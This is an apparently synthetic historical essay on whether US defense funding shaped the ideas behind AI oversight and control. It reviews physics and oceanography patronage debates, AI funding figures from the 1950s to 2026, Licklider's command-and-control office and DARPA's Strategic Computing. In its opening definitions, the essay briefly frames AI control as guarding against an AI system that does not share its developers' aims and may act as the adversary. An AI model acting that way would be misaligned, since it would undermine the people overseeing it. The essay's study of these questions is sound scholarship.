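# How military patronage shaped the assumptions built into AI control and oversight

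## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

For decades the US Department of Defense was the largest funder of American research in artificial intelligence (AI). During that time it also wanted computers for *command and control*, the military practice of directing forces through a hierarchy that gathers information, makes decisions and issues orders. According to Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2018), the Air Force alone began work on nearly two dozen "command and control systems" in the late 1950s, which applied digital electronics to nuclear warfare.

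In AI safety research, *AI oversight* covers the means by which people check, correct or stop what an AI system does. *AI control* is narrower and covers measures that keep an AI system within set limits even if it does not share its developers' aims. Some historians think that a military picture of control survives in the field because of *patronage*, which is sustained funding of research by a sponsor with interests of its own, whether or not the sponsor directs the work. If they are right, defense patronage left an *imprint* on AI, meaning a lasting effect on what the field assumes, beyond any effect on how much research got done. *The Closed World*, Paul Edwards's history of Cold War computing, is a well-known book in this line.

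Three concepts make good test cases because they resemble military practice. Levels of autonomy rank systems by how much they decide or do without a person. In human-on-the-loop oversight, a system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, whereas with a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. Adversarial threat modeling means working out who might attack a system, what they can do and what needs protecting. In work on AI control, the attacker may be the AI system itself. A military commander also delegates by degrees, monitors units that are already moving, and plans against an enemy. But factory managers delegate and monitor too, and banks plan against thieves, so the resemblance is only a reason to investigate.

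### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that defense needs determined how the AI field understands control. On this view, AI researchers think in terms of graded delegation, a watching supervisor and an adversary because the Pentagon needed those things, and they would think differently under another patron. The historian Stuart Leslie took a similar position on science generally in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). He wrote, in a passage quoted in the essay *Science policy and the Cold War*, that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science".

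The weak form of the claim is that defense money favored some ideas over others. The ideas might have existed without it, but those that interested a defense agency got the students and the machines. Ian Hacking came close to this claim in *Weapons Research and the Form of Scientific Knowledge* (1986), observing that the standard indexes of new work in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine would look very different under different research priorities.

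The weak form follows almost automatically once a sponsor pays for most of a field, and it is nearly impossible to refute unless its defenders name the ideas that lost out. The strong form would be much more interesting if true, but it is much harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened had history gone differently.

### The argument over American physics

Historians of physics have argued about military patronage since the 1980s. Paul Forman started the debate with his article "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), and David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, goes through its figures in a lecture. US funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense agencies supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though the government had set up the civilian National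 Science Foundation in between.

Those shares count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency, though it was formally civilian. The historian Daniel Kevles, Forman's best-known critic, writes in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995) that the commission devoted its research overwhelmingly to the military uses of atomic energy, which is a reason to count it that way. But it also paid for giant particle accelerators, and the physicist Robert Wilson testified in the 1960s that accelerators had nothing to do directly with national defense. Kevles thinks the government funded them for prestige and in case they produced something useful to national security. So although the 98% is a good measure of who paid for the research, it doesn't reliably show what they wanted from it.

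Forman argued that military money had redirected physics, and that physicists who did basic research under military sponsorship enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy". Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995), contrasts that phrase with Kevles's view of the same years. Forman based his argument partly on a comparison with Europe. According to Hashimoto's survey of the debate, *Science after 1940* (1998), he attributed the practical, instrument-minded style of American atomic physics to physicists' involvement in weapons projects.

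Kevles replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defense agencies were the principal patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he saw the result as diversification. Particle physics flourished, and so did fields with direct security uses, such as quantum electronics and microelectronics. According to Wang's summary, Kevles held that most physicists welcomed this. He also doubted that there was ever a "true" physics from which the military could divert the field. His example, as Hashimoto reports it, was fluid mechanics, which has always owed a good deal to ships, airplanes and missiles.

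Kevles and Forman largely agree about who paid, but they disagree about how to interpret a scientist's free choice to do work the patron happens to want. Kevles describes a Defense Department that listened to leading academics about what was worth studying, and a system that ran "without overt political control". Forman could accept that description and still call the scientists' freedom an illusion. Roger Geiger, a historian of education, questioned the baseline instead. He argued that university research would have stayed far smaller without defense support, and that this would have been a greater distortion. That is a fair objection to the word "distortion", but it concerns the amount of research, and a bigger field can still carry its sponsor's assumptions.

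In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), Joan Bromberg examined the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that believers in distortion had used as their main example. She found the same people working on military devices and foundational questions at the same time. Marlan Scully, whose case she follows closely, did applied and basic research that informed each other. This counts against a simple picture in which devices crowded out deep questions. The field as a whole could still have tilted toward devices, since a few people could do both while most jobs and equipment went to device work. But Bromberg's findings do mean that a researcher on a Pentagon grant may hold ideas the Pentagon never asked for.

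Kaiser makes a different complaint, calling Forman's analysis "dollar determinism" because it skips the steps by which money might change ideas. He studied why philosophical discussion disappeared from American graduate courses in quantum mechanics after the war. He found that some veterans of the big weapons projects went home and taught the subject philosophically, which counts against wartime pragmatism as the explanation. He also found no correlation between a department's teaching style and where its students got jobs. Teaching style did correlate with class size. According to the slides for his lecture *Cold War Classroom*, "philosophical" courses in the mid-1950s averaged about 13 students and gave about 13% of their material to interpretation, while "pragmatic" courses averaged about 39 students and gave it under 3%. In Western Europe, where enrollments put little pressure on teachers,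 textbooks kept their long sections on philosophy.

This does not rule out the patronage story, though. American classes were large partly because officials and leading physicists treated trained physicists as a military stockpile. Defense needs may therefore have changed how Americans thought about quantum mechanics by crowding lecture rooms, even if no funder cared about the philosophy of the subject. If something similar happened in AI, a search for funders' instructions would miss it.

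### The Navy's ocean

The most persuasive case for an imprint comes from oceanography, in Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021). In their review of the book, Watkins and Ohnesorge distinguish six kinds of influence the US Navy had as a dominant funder, including influence over which questions got priority and who could see the data. The one most relevant to AI is a change in how scientists conceived of what they studied. The Navy funded research on the thermocline, a layer of rapid temperature change in the ocean, because it interfered with sonar. That research led to a major model of how deep water circulates. Oreskes writes that nearly everyone else had ignored this aspect of the ocean. Marine biology, which had little to do with naval missions, went largely without support.

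A reader can follow that chain from an operational problem to a grant to a concept. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that when military funding dropped at the end of the Cold War, oceanographers shifted toward environmental issues and had trouble adjusting to a wider set of stakeholders. The reviewer also wanted more on how the Navy itself saw the relationship, which is a real gap in an argument about the effects of a patron's needs.

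Oreskes also argues that oceanographers, looking back, pretended that military interests had not shaped or motivated their work. She describes this as painting their projects white, the reverse of the usual story that they "painted their projects blue" by pretending to military relevance to get Navy money. Some may have deluded themselves, and some may have wanted to look trustworthy. Others shared the Navy's anti-communism so fully that they took its priorities for granted. A scientist's sincere recollection that nobody told the laboratory what to think is therefore weak evidence that the funder had no influence.

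### Four questions

These disputes suggest four questions to put to each of the three AI concepts.

1. Is there a documented path from funder to idea?
2. Does the idea fit a specifically military need?
3. Did it also arise without military money?
4. Did it last after the money left?

A documented path looks something like the thermocline case, with a stated need, a contract or report that responds to it, and later work that uses the result. Given Bromberg's work, a paper's acknowledgment of a defense agency is not enough to establish one.

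The transistor illustrates a specifically military need. Hashimoto writes that Bell Laboratories pursued silicon transistors instead of germanium ones to meet a military order. Military electronics, unlike television sets, had to survive strong radiation and temperatures above 100°C. It would be odd to explain the choice of silicon without mentioning the military. Many ideas about supervising machines don't reflect a specifically military need. For example, the rule that somebody should be able to stop the machine is as good in a sawmill as on a warship.

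The transistor also shows why it is useful to look elsewhere, because the Japanese electronics industry, under a civilian ministry, concentrated on germanium. The most damaging evidence against the strong form of the claim would be an independent civilian origin. A civilian laboratory that copied a defense report would not count, because it belongs to the documented path. Someone has to look for independent origins deliberately, because histories written by "following the money" leave out vast areas of research that did not interest the military, as Wolfe points out in *Defending Cold War Science*.

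Any sponsor can expect some deference while it is paying, so a patron's influence counts as an imprint only if it persists after the money stops. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, describes how American plasma physicists' idea of basic research narrowed in the 1970s, when money for fusion power was plentiful, after being broader in the previous, leaner decade. An effect that rises and falls with the budget is ordinary influence. Even persistence is ambiguous evidence, because an idea may last simply because it is useful, or may lose its patron's assumptions as it spreads. Game theory, for example, began as a set of tools for studying war and became vital to peace studies and even to evolutionary biology (Heyck and Kaiser 2010, *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*).

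Heyck and Kaiser also report that, in the histories they survey, the source and scale of patronage did not determine what research found. This should lower our starting confidence in the strong form of the claim. For example, one military-funded study, based on interviews with refugees, concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

To support the strong form, a concept must have a documented path, a specifically military fit, and no independent civilian origin, and it must have outlasted the defense funding. The weak form allows a civilian origin, but it still requires the documented path and some sign that defense money made the idea more prominent than its competitors.

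### An invented example

Suppose that in 1975 a Navy office pays a university laboratory to build unmanned submersibles, and the laboratory writes a "silence rule" that a vehicle must stop and surface if it loses contact with its operator. Fifty years later, a software company gives its AI agents the same rule, and an agent halts if it receives no message from its user for ten minutes.

The path is well documented, since the Navy's contract requires such a rule and the company's design document cites the laboratory's report. The military fit is poor, because a navy might well prefer a lost vehicle to stay hidden, while any owner would want it back. A search then finds the same rule in a mining firm's 1968 manual for remote-controlled loaders, with no link to a defense contract. The Navy cancels its program in 1985, but the rule remains in use. In this story, the weak form holds up fairly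 well, since Navy money brought the rule to this company. The strong form fails, because the miners developed the rule independently.

Suppose the vehicle also had to erase its memory when it stopped, so that an enemy who captured it would learn nothing, and that no civilian firm had ever had such a rule. If AI agents in an accounting office still erased their memories whenever the user went to lunch, and nobody there could explain why, that would be an imprint.

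### Why shared words prove little

Shared vocabulary is poor evidence that military patronage shaped the assumptions built into AI control and oversight. The suspicion usually starts because military officers and AI researchers both talk about control, autonomy and adversaries. But two groups can share a word because both took it from a third, and engineers spoke of controlling steam engines long before anyone built a computer. The armed forces can also borrow words from civilian engineers.

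Researchers also choose words to suit their funders. Soviet science officially had no place for merely theoretical work, and Wolfe notes that the more successful Soviet scientists continued doing basic research and learned to describe it in Communist terms. Command-and-control language in an American grant proposal may likewise be there to suit the funder. If Oreskes is right about the white paint, military influence can also be present where the language is civilian, as it would be if the company had renamed its naval memory-wiping rule "session hygiene".

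## Who paid for AI research

The argument that military patronage shaped AI starts with the Defense Department's role as the largest funder of American AI research from the early 1960s through the 1990s. The department was not the largest funder of the workshop that gave the field its name, and whether it is the largest funder of AI research today depends on what one counts as AI.

### From a $7,500 grant to Project MAC

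AI research had civilian sponsors when it started. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on machine intelligence, which took place in 1956. He applied with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the foundation's officers were skeptical but gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. The companies were to pay their own employees. Private money had also paid for much of the research that led up to the workshop.

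The military funded AI research almost from the start. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth to report on work that produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for nearly all of that work, and for the computer, through RAND, the think tank it had set up after the Second World War. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, the most important of the early neural networks, in a university laboratory with Navy money, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky got their start through a verbal agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return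 they supervised some of his graduate students.

These were modest sums. Funding grew much larger after 1962, when ARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency (DARPA since 1972), opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The projects it funded included Project MAC, an MIT project on letting many people share one computer. Project MAC had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it, some $770,000, on AI. That was about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant each year.

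Haigh repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, most of it at MIT and Stanford. Anyone who wanted to run a large AI laboratory in 1965 had very few possible funders. The civilian National Science Foundation (NSF) made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s, though it helped pay for computing facilities. IBM was another potential funder, but its interest cooled, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

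### The 1980s: 84% of the federal money

The best annual figures for the Cold War period cover 1984 to 1988. The National Research Council took them from a 1992 study by Goldstein and split them into basic and applied research. The last two rows below combine the two.

| Federal AI research | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $ millions | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
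| Defense share of basic | 73% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| Applied, $ millions | 61.5 | 94.0 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188.0 |
| Defense share of applied | 92% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| All, $ millions | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252.0 | 257.0 | 274.0 |
| Defense share of all | 84% | 84% | 86% | 86% | 84% |

In 1984 DARPA and the other defense agencies spent $88.6 million on AI research ($32.1 million basic and $56.5 million applied), about 84% of the $105.6 million total. In 1988 they spent $229 million ($51 million basic and $178 million applied), again about 84% of the $274 million total.

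The overall defense share held steady while the defense share of basic research fell by 14 points, because applied research grew from 58% of the total to 69% and the military paid for nearly all of it. The Pentagon's spending on basic research rose over those years, but its share fell because civilian agencies nearly tripled theirs, from $12 million to $35 million. Someone who quoted only the shares for basic research could wrongly conclude that the Pentagon was withdrawing from AI.

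Strategic Computing, DARPA's program to develop AI through military applications, accounts for much of the defense total. It spent $49 million in 1984 and $115 million in 1988. Without it, the defense share would have been 70% in 1984 and 72% in 1988. The government classified the whole program as applied research, even though its goals required fundamental advances. The Research Council warns that such labels are somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence, so the split between basic and applied research is less reliable than the total.

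These are also shares of federal funding, so they exclude the large sums that companies and venture capitalists were investing in AI in the same years. About 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, so 84% is not the military's share of funding for university AI research.

### How large the share is now

By the 1990s DARPA had spread its AI money over several programs with other names, which makes the total harder to work out. Its basic-research budget for information sciences, which included some AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Its applied program in intelligent systems and software had roughly $60 million in 1995.

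In the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), federal agencies report their research spending by subject. In fiscal 2024 the defense agencies spent $682 million, or 30%, of the $2,237 million that the government classified as AI research. Their share is 32% in both the estimate for 2025 and the proposal for 2026. The NSF had $550 million in 2024, and the administration proposed cutting that to $412 million for 2026.

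The defense share has dropped from 84% to less than a third, but the military hasn't stopped funding AI research. Adjusted for consumer prices, the $229 million of 1988 is worth about $600 million in 2024 dollars, not far below what the defense agencies spent in 2024. If the two counts are at all comparable, defense spending on AI research has barely grown in 36 years, while civilian agencies' spending has grown about 13-fold. The fourth question this report asks of each concept is whether it lasted after military funding ended. In AI that funding never ended, so we can only ask whether a concept does well in places that don't depend on it.

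Even the 30% defense share depends on what counts as AI research. The same supplement lists AI work within programs whose main purpose is something else, such as data analysis or cybersecurity. Including this work raises the 2024 total to $3,911 million and lowers the defense share to 21%. The National Institutes of Health becomes the largest funder, at $1,270 million, and the NSF, at $825 million, slightly exceeds the defense agencies, at $806 million. Whether the Pentagon is still the largest federal funder of AI research therefore depends on whether projects such as a medical database that uses machine learning count as AI research.

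*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation in 2024. That is more than twice the broader figure above, probably because it includes late-stage development and testing.

The largest number comes from the *Overview* (2026) of the fiscal 2027 budget request by the Department of War, a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025. The department requested $58.5 billion for AI and a joint command-and-control system. Of this, $46 billion would go to computing infrastructure over several years, and it depends on a separate spending bill that Congress had not passed when the department made the request. Only $2.2 billion, less than 4%, is for research and development of AI techniques, so the $58.5 billion is an accurate figure for the military AI request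 but a poor guide to who pays researchers.

Budget categories also change. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, the 2026 request was the first to give autonomy its own category, with $13.4 billion. Of that, $9.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft. A historian looking for this category in earlier budgets would see autonomy spending jump from zero to $13.4 billion, though much of the change was in the bookkeeping.

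### Universities, philanthropy and companies

Most of the historical argument is about academic researchers, and the military is still the largest federal sponsor of university computing research. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, federal agencies paid for $2,597 million of university research in computer and information sciences in fiscal 2024. Defense supplied $1,151 million of it, or 44%, and the NSF $910 million, or 35%. The survey does not report AI separately.

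Across all fields, defense supplied 16% of federal money for university research. That share is low mainly because the government spends so much on medicine, so comparing computing with it makes computing look unusually military. Computing's defense share was close to that of engineering, at 45%, and far below that of aerospace engineering, at 67%.

The money is also concentrated. In figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, five universities spent 53% of the defense money for computing: Johns Hopkins, Georgia Tech, Southern California, Penn State and Carnegie Mellon. MIT spent $33.5 million and Stanford $5.7 million. The University of California, Berkeley, reported $19,000, which can't be a fair measure of its defense-funded computing work. Berkeley teaches computer science in a joint department with electrical engineering, and it reported $31.9 million of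 defense money under engineering, so some of its computing work is probably counted there.

Carnegie Mellon is the usual example of a leading AI university that depends on the military. Widder and colleagues write that it gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, citing a university presentation from March 2023, and that it ranks third among universities in defense funding. It ranks fifteenth in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics survey for 2024, with $107.2 million from defense. That was 38% of its $280.2 million in federal research money, and so at most 38% of its research money from all sources. In computing, defense supplied 45% of the federal money.

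The 42% and 38% figures may differ partly because they cover different years. The gap in rank is more likely due to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored center that Carnegie Mellon runs, because the federal survey excludes centers of that type. By either count, the university relies heavily on defense money.

Philanthropy and business contribute little to university computing research by comparison. *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists $3,956 million in computing spending from all sources in 2024. Nonprofit organizations gave $110 million (3%), businesses gave $188 million (5%), and the universities themselves put in $857 million. Defense money made up 29% of the total.

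A small share of funding can still matter in a small subfield. The Dartmouth grant was tiny, but few later grants have had as much effect on how people in computing understood their work.

Companies now spend more on AI than all these funders, but mainly on their own staff and data centers, which university surveys don't count. The National Science and Technology Council says federal AI research is intended to complement industry's investments. The Department of War plans to give its whole workforce access to the latest models from the top American AI companies. In the 1960s the Pentagon paid for the leading AI laboratories and asked for little in particular. Now it also buys finished models, and others paid for most of the research behind them. This weakens any argument that today's defense budget directly shaped the assumptions in today's models. The companies' researchers may still have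 learned those assumptions in university departments that defense money built.

### From share to influence

If the military provided 84% of AI funding, or an even larger share in the 1960s, how much can we infer from that about the field's ideas?

Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, and Haigh concludes that AI "was not exceptional". This is a reason for caution about explaining AI's assumptions by the military's share of its funding. If a share that large were enough to fill a field with ideas about graded delegation and watchful supervisors, those ideas should appear in every field with the same patron, including solid-state physics, where they would be surprising. A defender of the explanation could answer that AI was different because it was about machines that make decisions, which is what commanders wanted. That may be right,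 but the argument then rests on what the sponsor wanted and how researchers responded, and depends very little on the size of the share.

Military spending on other computing projects may also be a better place to look for military influence than the AI budget. IBM earned more in the 1950s from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air defense network, than from its new lines of standard computers. Funding for AI was small compared with such projects. Designing the air defense consoles to meet military needs could have influenced how engineers thought about a person supervising a machine, even without any grants for AI.

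Budgets also don't show the conditions attached to the money. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell around 1970, but the agency began to demand more interim reports and more tangible results. The researchers felt constrained by these demands.

Newell later stressed that his early work with Simon reflected the program of their business school at Carnegie, which wanted to make the study of management quantitative, even though the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for most of the work. But the Air Force and ONR were also major sponsors of the school, along with the Ford Foundation, so it is hard to call the school's program independent of them.

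When several sponsors fund the same research, the budget doesn't show how much credit each deserves. Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland did much to revive neural networks in the 1980s. Pyati, in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, credits their discoveries to sustained support from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF. Pyati writes for an association of research universities, which has an interest in showing that curiosity-driven research benefits the military. Still, the mix of sponsors makes it hard to call neural networks either a military or a civilian idea.

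There is better evidence that defense money affected *who* was influential. The money went to a few laboratories that trained many of the field's leaders. At the main international AI conference in 1977, six of the nine invited papers came from McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Simon's academic descendants. But the field was already much larger than its best-funded sites. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while DARPA was putting more conditions on its funding. Many of those members worked at places that had never had a large defense contract, though they may have learned AI from people who had worked at places with one. Spending data can't show whether this was so.

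The National Research Council's history also acknowledges that it relied largely on published accounts, technical papers, reports from the big AI centers and interviews with those centers' leaders, and drew little from the records of funding agencies or researchers. This hardly affects the spending totals, but it is a more serious problem for the statement that Project MAC's AI money came with "few specific objectives", because successful recipients would be likely to remember it that way. The proposals that ARPA turned down, and the letters in which its managers told applicants what to change, would be much better evidence of whether the money came with assumptions about control.

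## What program histories and participants report

The people who gave out the Pentagon's money for AI, and some who received it, left memos, interviews and memoirs. Historians have used this material to reach opposite conclusions about how much the military influenced AI.

### Licklider's battle

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had studied hearing, became the first director of IPTO in October 1962, when ARPA called the office Command and Control Research. The office existed because the Kennedy administration had given ARPA the job of improving command and control in 1961. It started with one contract and a surplus computer from SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the air defense network. In SAGE, computers combined radar reports into a picture of the sky, which officers at consoles used to direct the defense.

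Licklider spent much of the money on interactive computing, in which a person works at a machine that responds at once, and on time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine. Most computer users at the time handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later for a printout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider had already made a military argument for changing this: a battle would be over before a commander could get results from a computer of the usual kind. The commander would formulate his problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and the following week get a sheet of paper 20 feet long that suggested a tactic worth simulating.

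"Man-Computer Symbiosis" also makes a longer argument for the idea that has nothing to do with war, even though the idea sounds like a response to a military need. In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking for information, plotting graphs, and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He once calculated for several hours to make a comparison that then took a few seconds. He concluded that a computer should do the clerical part while he watched and asked questions.

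In 1988 Licklider described the origin of the paper to two historians, Aspray and Norberg (*J. C. R. Licklider Interview*). He mentioned those measurements and a hundred or so graphs that he had once laid out on a floor to look at from a mezzanine. He brought up the battle only when he explained how he got the ARPA job. He had told Eugene Fubini, a Pentagon official, that command and control was essentially a problem of interaction between people and computers, and that nobody could direct a battle if he had to write the program in the middle of it. Fubini agreed. At ARPA, Licklider said "interactive computing" whenever he could, until the Secretary of Defense's staff said it too. He remembered little pressure to make a military case for anything.

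The battle was only partly a sales pitch, because Licklider's ideas had a military history that began long before he met Fubini. He had worked on radar displays at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and he had an Air Force contract that he described as essentially command and control. In August 1957, at the end of the summer in which he timed himself, he finished "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking", a manuscript for an Air Force study. It proposed a network of computer centers modeled on SAGE's, with scientists and engineers at the consoles. By 1958 he was using the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" in a report for a committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems. The Air Force also paid for most of the work behind the 1960 paper.

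Licklider had the idea before he joined the command-and-control office, but a good part of it came from SAGE, an earlier military project. SAGE doesn't explain how he divided the work between person and machine, which matters most for oversight. Licklider complained about "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had set out to automate everything and then used people for whatever the machine couldn't manage. He wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results because he thought they were better at these things. He expected the arrangement to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. Although a modern reader may see this as human oversight, Licklider did not propose it to keep a dangerous machine in check.

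Licklider's choices in office also fit poorly with a program driven by military requirements. In the interview with Aspray and Norberg, he listed what he had wanted from MIT, his first big contract, and none of it was specifically military: interactive computing, time-sharing, artificial intelligence, good people, and a summer study to bring the field together. Time-sharing was an odd priority for a command-and-control office, because early time-shared systems couldn't support the graphics a commander would need. When Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) proposed an interactive workstation with its own computer, Licklider asked him to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart later called the first year very unproductive.

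Licklider's April 1963 memo to his researchers, *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting*, is better evidence than the interview because he wrote it at the time, for people who depended on his funding. Its main example runs for pages and describes a researcher at a console who borrows programs over a network to fit curves to data from a listening test. Near the end, Licklider wrote that he had intended to review ARPA's interests in command and control but had to catch a plane. He assured his readers that the military greatly needed solutions to the same problems, and that ARPA could deal separately with any that arose only in a military context.

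He pressed the military case lightly in both the memo and the interview, but his descriptions of his job differ. He signed the memo as director of Behavioral Sciences and of Command and Control Research. In the 1988 interview, twenty-five years later, he said he didn't think anyone had ever told him to run command and control, remembering the job as more civilian than it had been.

Licklider defended all this on principle, telling Aspray and Norberg that the military, the businessman and the scientist need the same thing if you look at their needs in large enough blocks. He also said that their needs differ in the details. A scientist who works on speech recognition wants a machine that can follow continuous speech, while an intelligence officer may only want to pick out a few critical words, such as "Secretary of Defense". Licklider said he would have had to be specific if he had stayed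 longer than two years. The researchers' freedom in those years may therefore be partly due to how new the program was.

The sponsor's view of the human role also varied. The 1961 study that led to the office treated automated command and control as the ultimate goal, and kept people at the center mainly on the grounds that others were overrating what computers could do. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in 1964, thought interest in symbiosis would fade. He predicted that in the distant future computers would sense the world and act on it directly, without a human partner at a console. The office's first two directors thus disagreed about something basic while serving the same military mission, which suggests that the mission didn't determine how AI researchers pictured human control.

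### "Direct and apparent"

At the end of the 1960s, Congress tried to tie the Defense Department's research more closely to military needs. Senator Mike Mansfield believed that the department was out of control in Vietnam and should stick to its main business, leaving basic science to agencies such as the NSF. His amendment barred the department from funding research without a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function or operation.

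The National Research Council dates the amendment to 1969. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI program of the 1980s, places it in the defense act of 1970 and says that Congress repealed it the following year. The two accounts are consistent because Congress attached the amendment to the authorization act for fiscal 1970, which became law in November 1969. In October 1970 the next year's act replaced it with a much weaker test that most computing projects could pass. A research project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

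Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM dates the restriction to 1973 and links it to ARPA's renaming. Neither happened that year, and the column probably conflates several events. ARPA became DARPA in March 1972. Roland and Shiman credit Congress with the new name, but the Defense Department made the change by its own directive.

The strict rule therefore lasted less than a year, but according to Roland and Shiman, the department changed its policies to comply and then left the changes in place. Larry Roberts, who was running IPTO, recalled that paperwork increased and that he had to add development projects to defend the research. He also recalled that the office emphasized possible impact over theory in its submissions to Congress about AI, so military language in AI budget documents from the early 1970s is an imperfect guide to how much the research itself changed.

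The research itself changed more under George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He mocked the agency as "NSF West" and demanded milestones and a measure of success for every program. By his own account, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people and not ask questions, which he called irresponsible. Basic research fell from about 60% of IPTO's funding at the start of the decade to about 40% under Heilmeier. He supported a simulated Navy command center and cut speech research on the grounds that it had missed its targets, which was disputed. The National Research Council reports that one system may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance.

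The leading AI laboratories were shocked to have to show military relevance in these years. Researchers who had been working to military requirements all along would have found this easy, so the shock is rough evidence for the Research Council's judgment that the laboratories' leaders could see the first 10 to 15 years of DARPA funding as "essentially unfettered" by immediate applications.

SRI's AI center, founded in 1966, aimed to build automatons that could gather and transmit information in a "hostile environment", which sounds like a military scout. Its researchers built a robot called Shakey and a planning program called STRIPS, which influenced AI for decades. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, on the assumption that nothing changed unless the robot changed it. This assumption left out any adversary, even though the research had started from a military-sounding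 purpose.

Still, not having to produce immediate applications gives researchers only limited freedom. They can adopt a certain view of what people are for in a large technical system even if a funder never asks for a product.

### Three military goals

DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983 and spent an extra $1 billion on it over ten years. This time its managers named military applications at the start: a pilot's associate for the Air Force, an autonomous land vehicle for the Army and a battle manager for the Navy.

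Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA had to invent uses for intelligent machines, and their history suggests that the services had not asked for them. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted applications that would "pull" the technology forward and win support from the services. Robert Kahn, who designed the program, first proposed an autonomous underwater vehicle. The Navy already had classified research on underwater navigation, so Kahn reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army. DARPA had therefore decided on autonomy before it chose a customer or decided between land and sea. Clint Kelly, who organized the applications, wanted the vehicle to walk, but his colleagues persuaded him to use wheels.

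DARPA wanted a land vehicle that could plan a route, recognize obstacles, revise its plan, and eventually drive at 60 km/h. Kelly asked vision researchers for a realistic schedule and added about 20% to their numbers, over their objections. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle and tested it near Denver. It followed a paved road for up to 4.5 km at about 10 km/h, and reached about 20 km/h on clear stretches. DARPA dropped the vehicle before the program ended, but Carnegie Mellon continued the research with its own vehicles. Roland and Shiman judged computer vision to be the most disappointing part of the AI work.

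The Pilot's Associate was to be five cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They would handle mission planning, aircraft status, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. One Air Force scientist recalled the statement of work as almost philosophical, with few detailed specifications, and thought this gave the researchers useful freedom. Contractors demonstrated versions in flight simulators, but the system did not enter service in a fighter. The Army later developed a version for helicopters.

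The Navy's application, the battle manager, became two projects. One, installed aboard ship, was to assess threats to a carrier group and recommend responses. The other was for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, where developers set up a test room near the operations center and supplied it with the same data the headquarters received. That project's first expert system monitored the fleet's readiness and helped staff decide which ships to assign. Officers tried the software and told the developers what to change. Of the three applications, the battle manager came closest to everyday military use, and the Navy, rather than DARPA, had set its requirements.

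The program as a whole never achieved the promised machine intelligence, though Roland and Shiman credit it with some remarkable technical successes. The National Research Council attributes the contractors' missed milestones to problems with the AI and with fitting it into larger systems.

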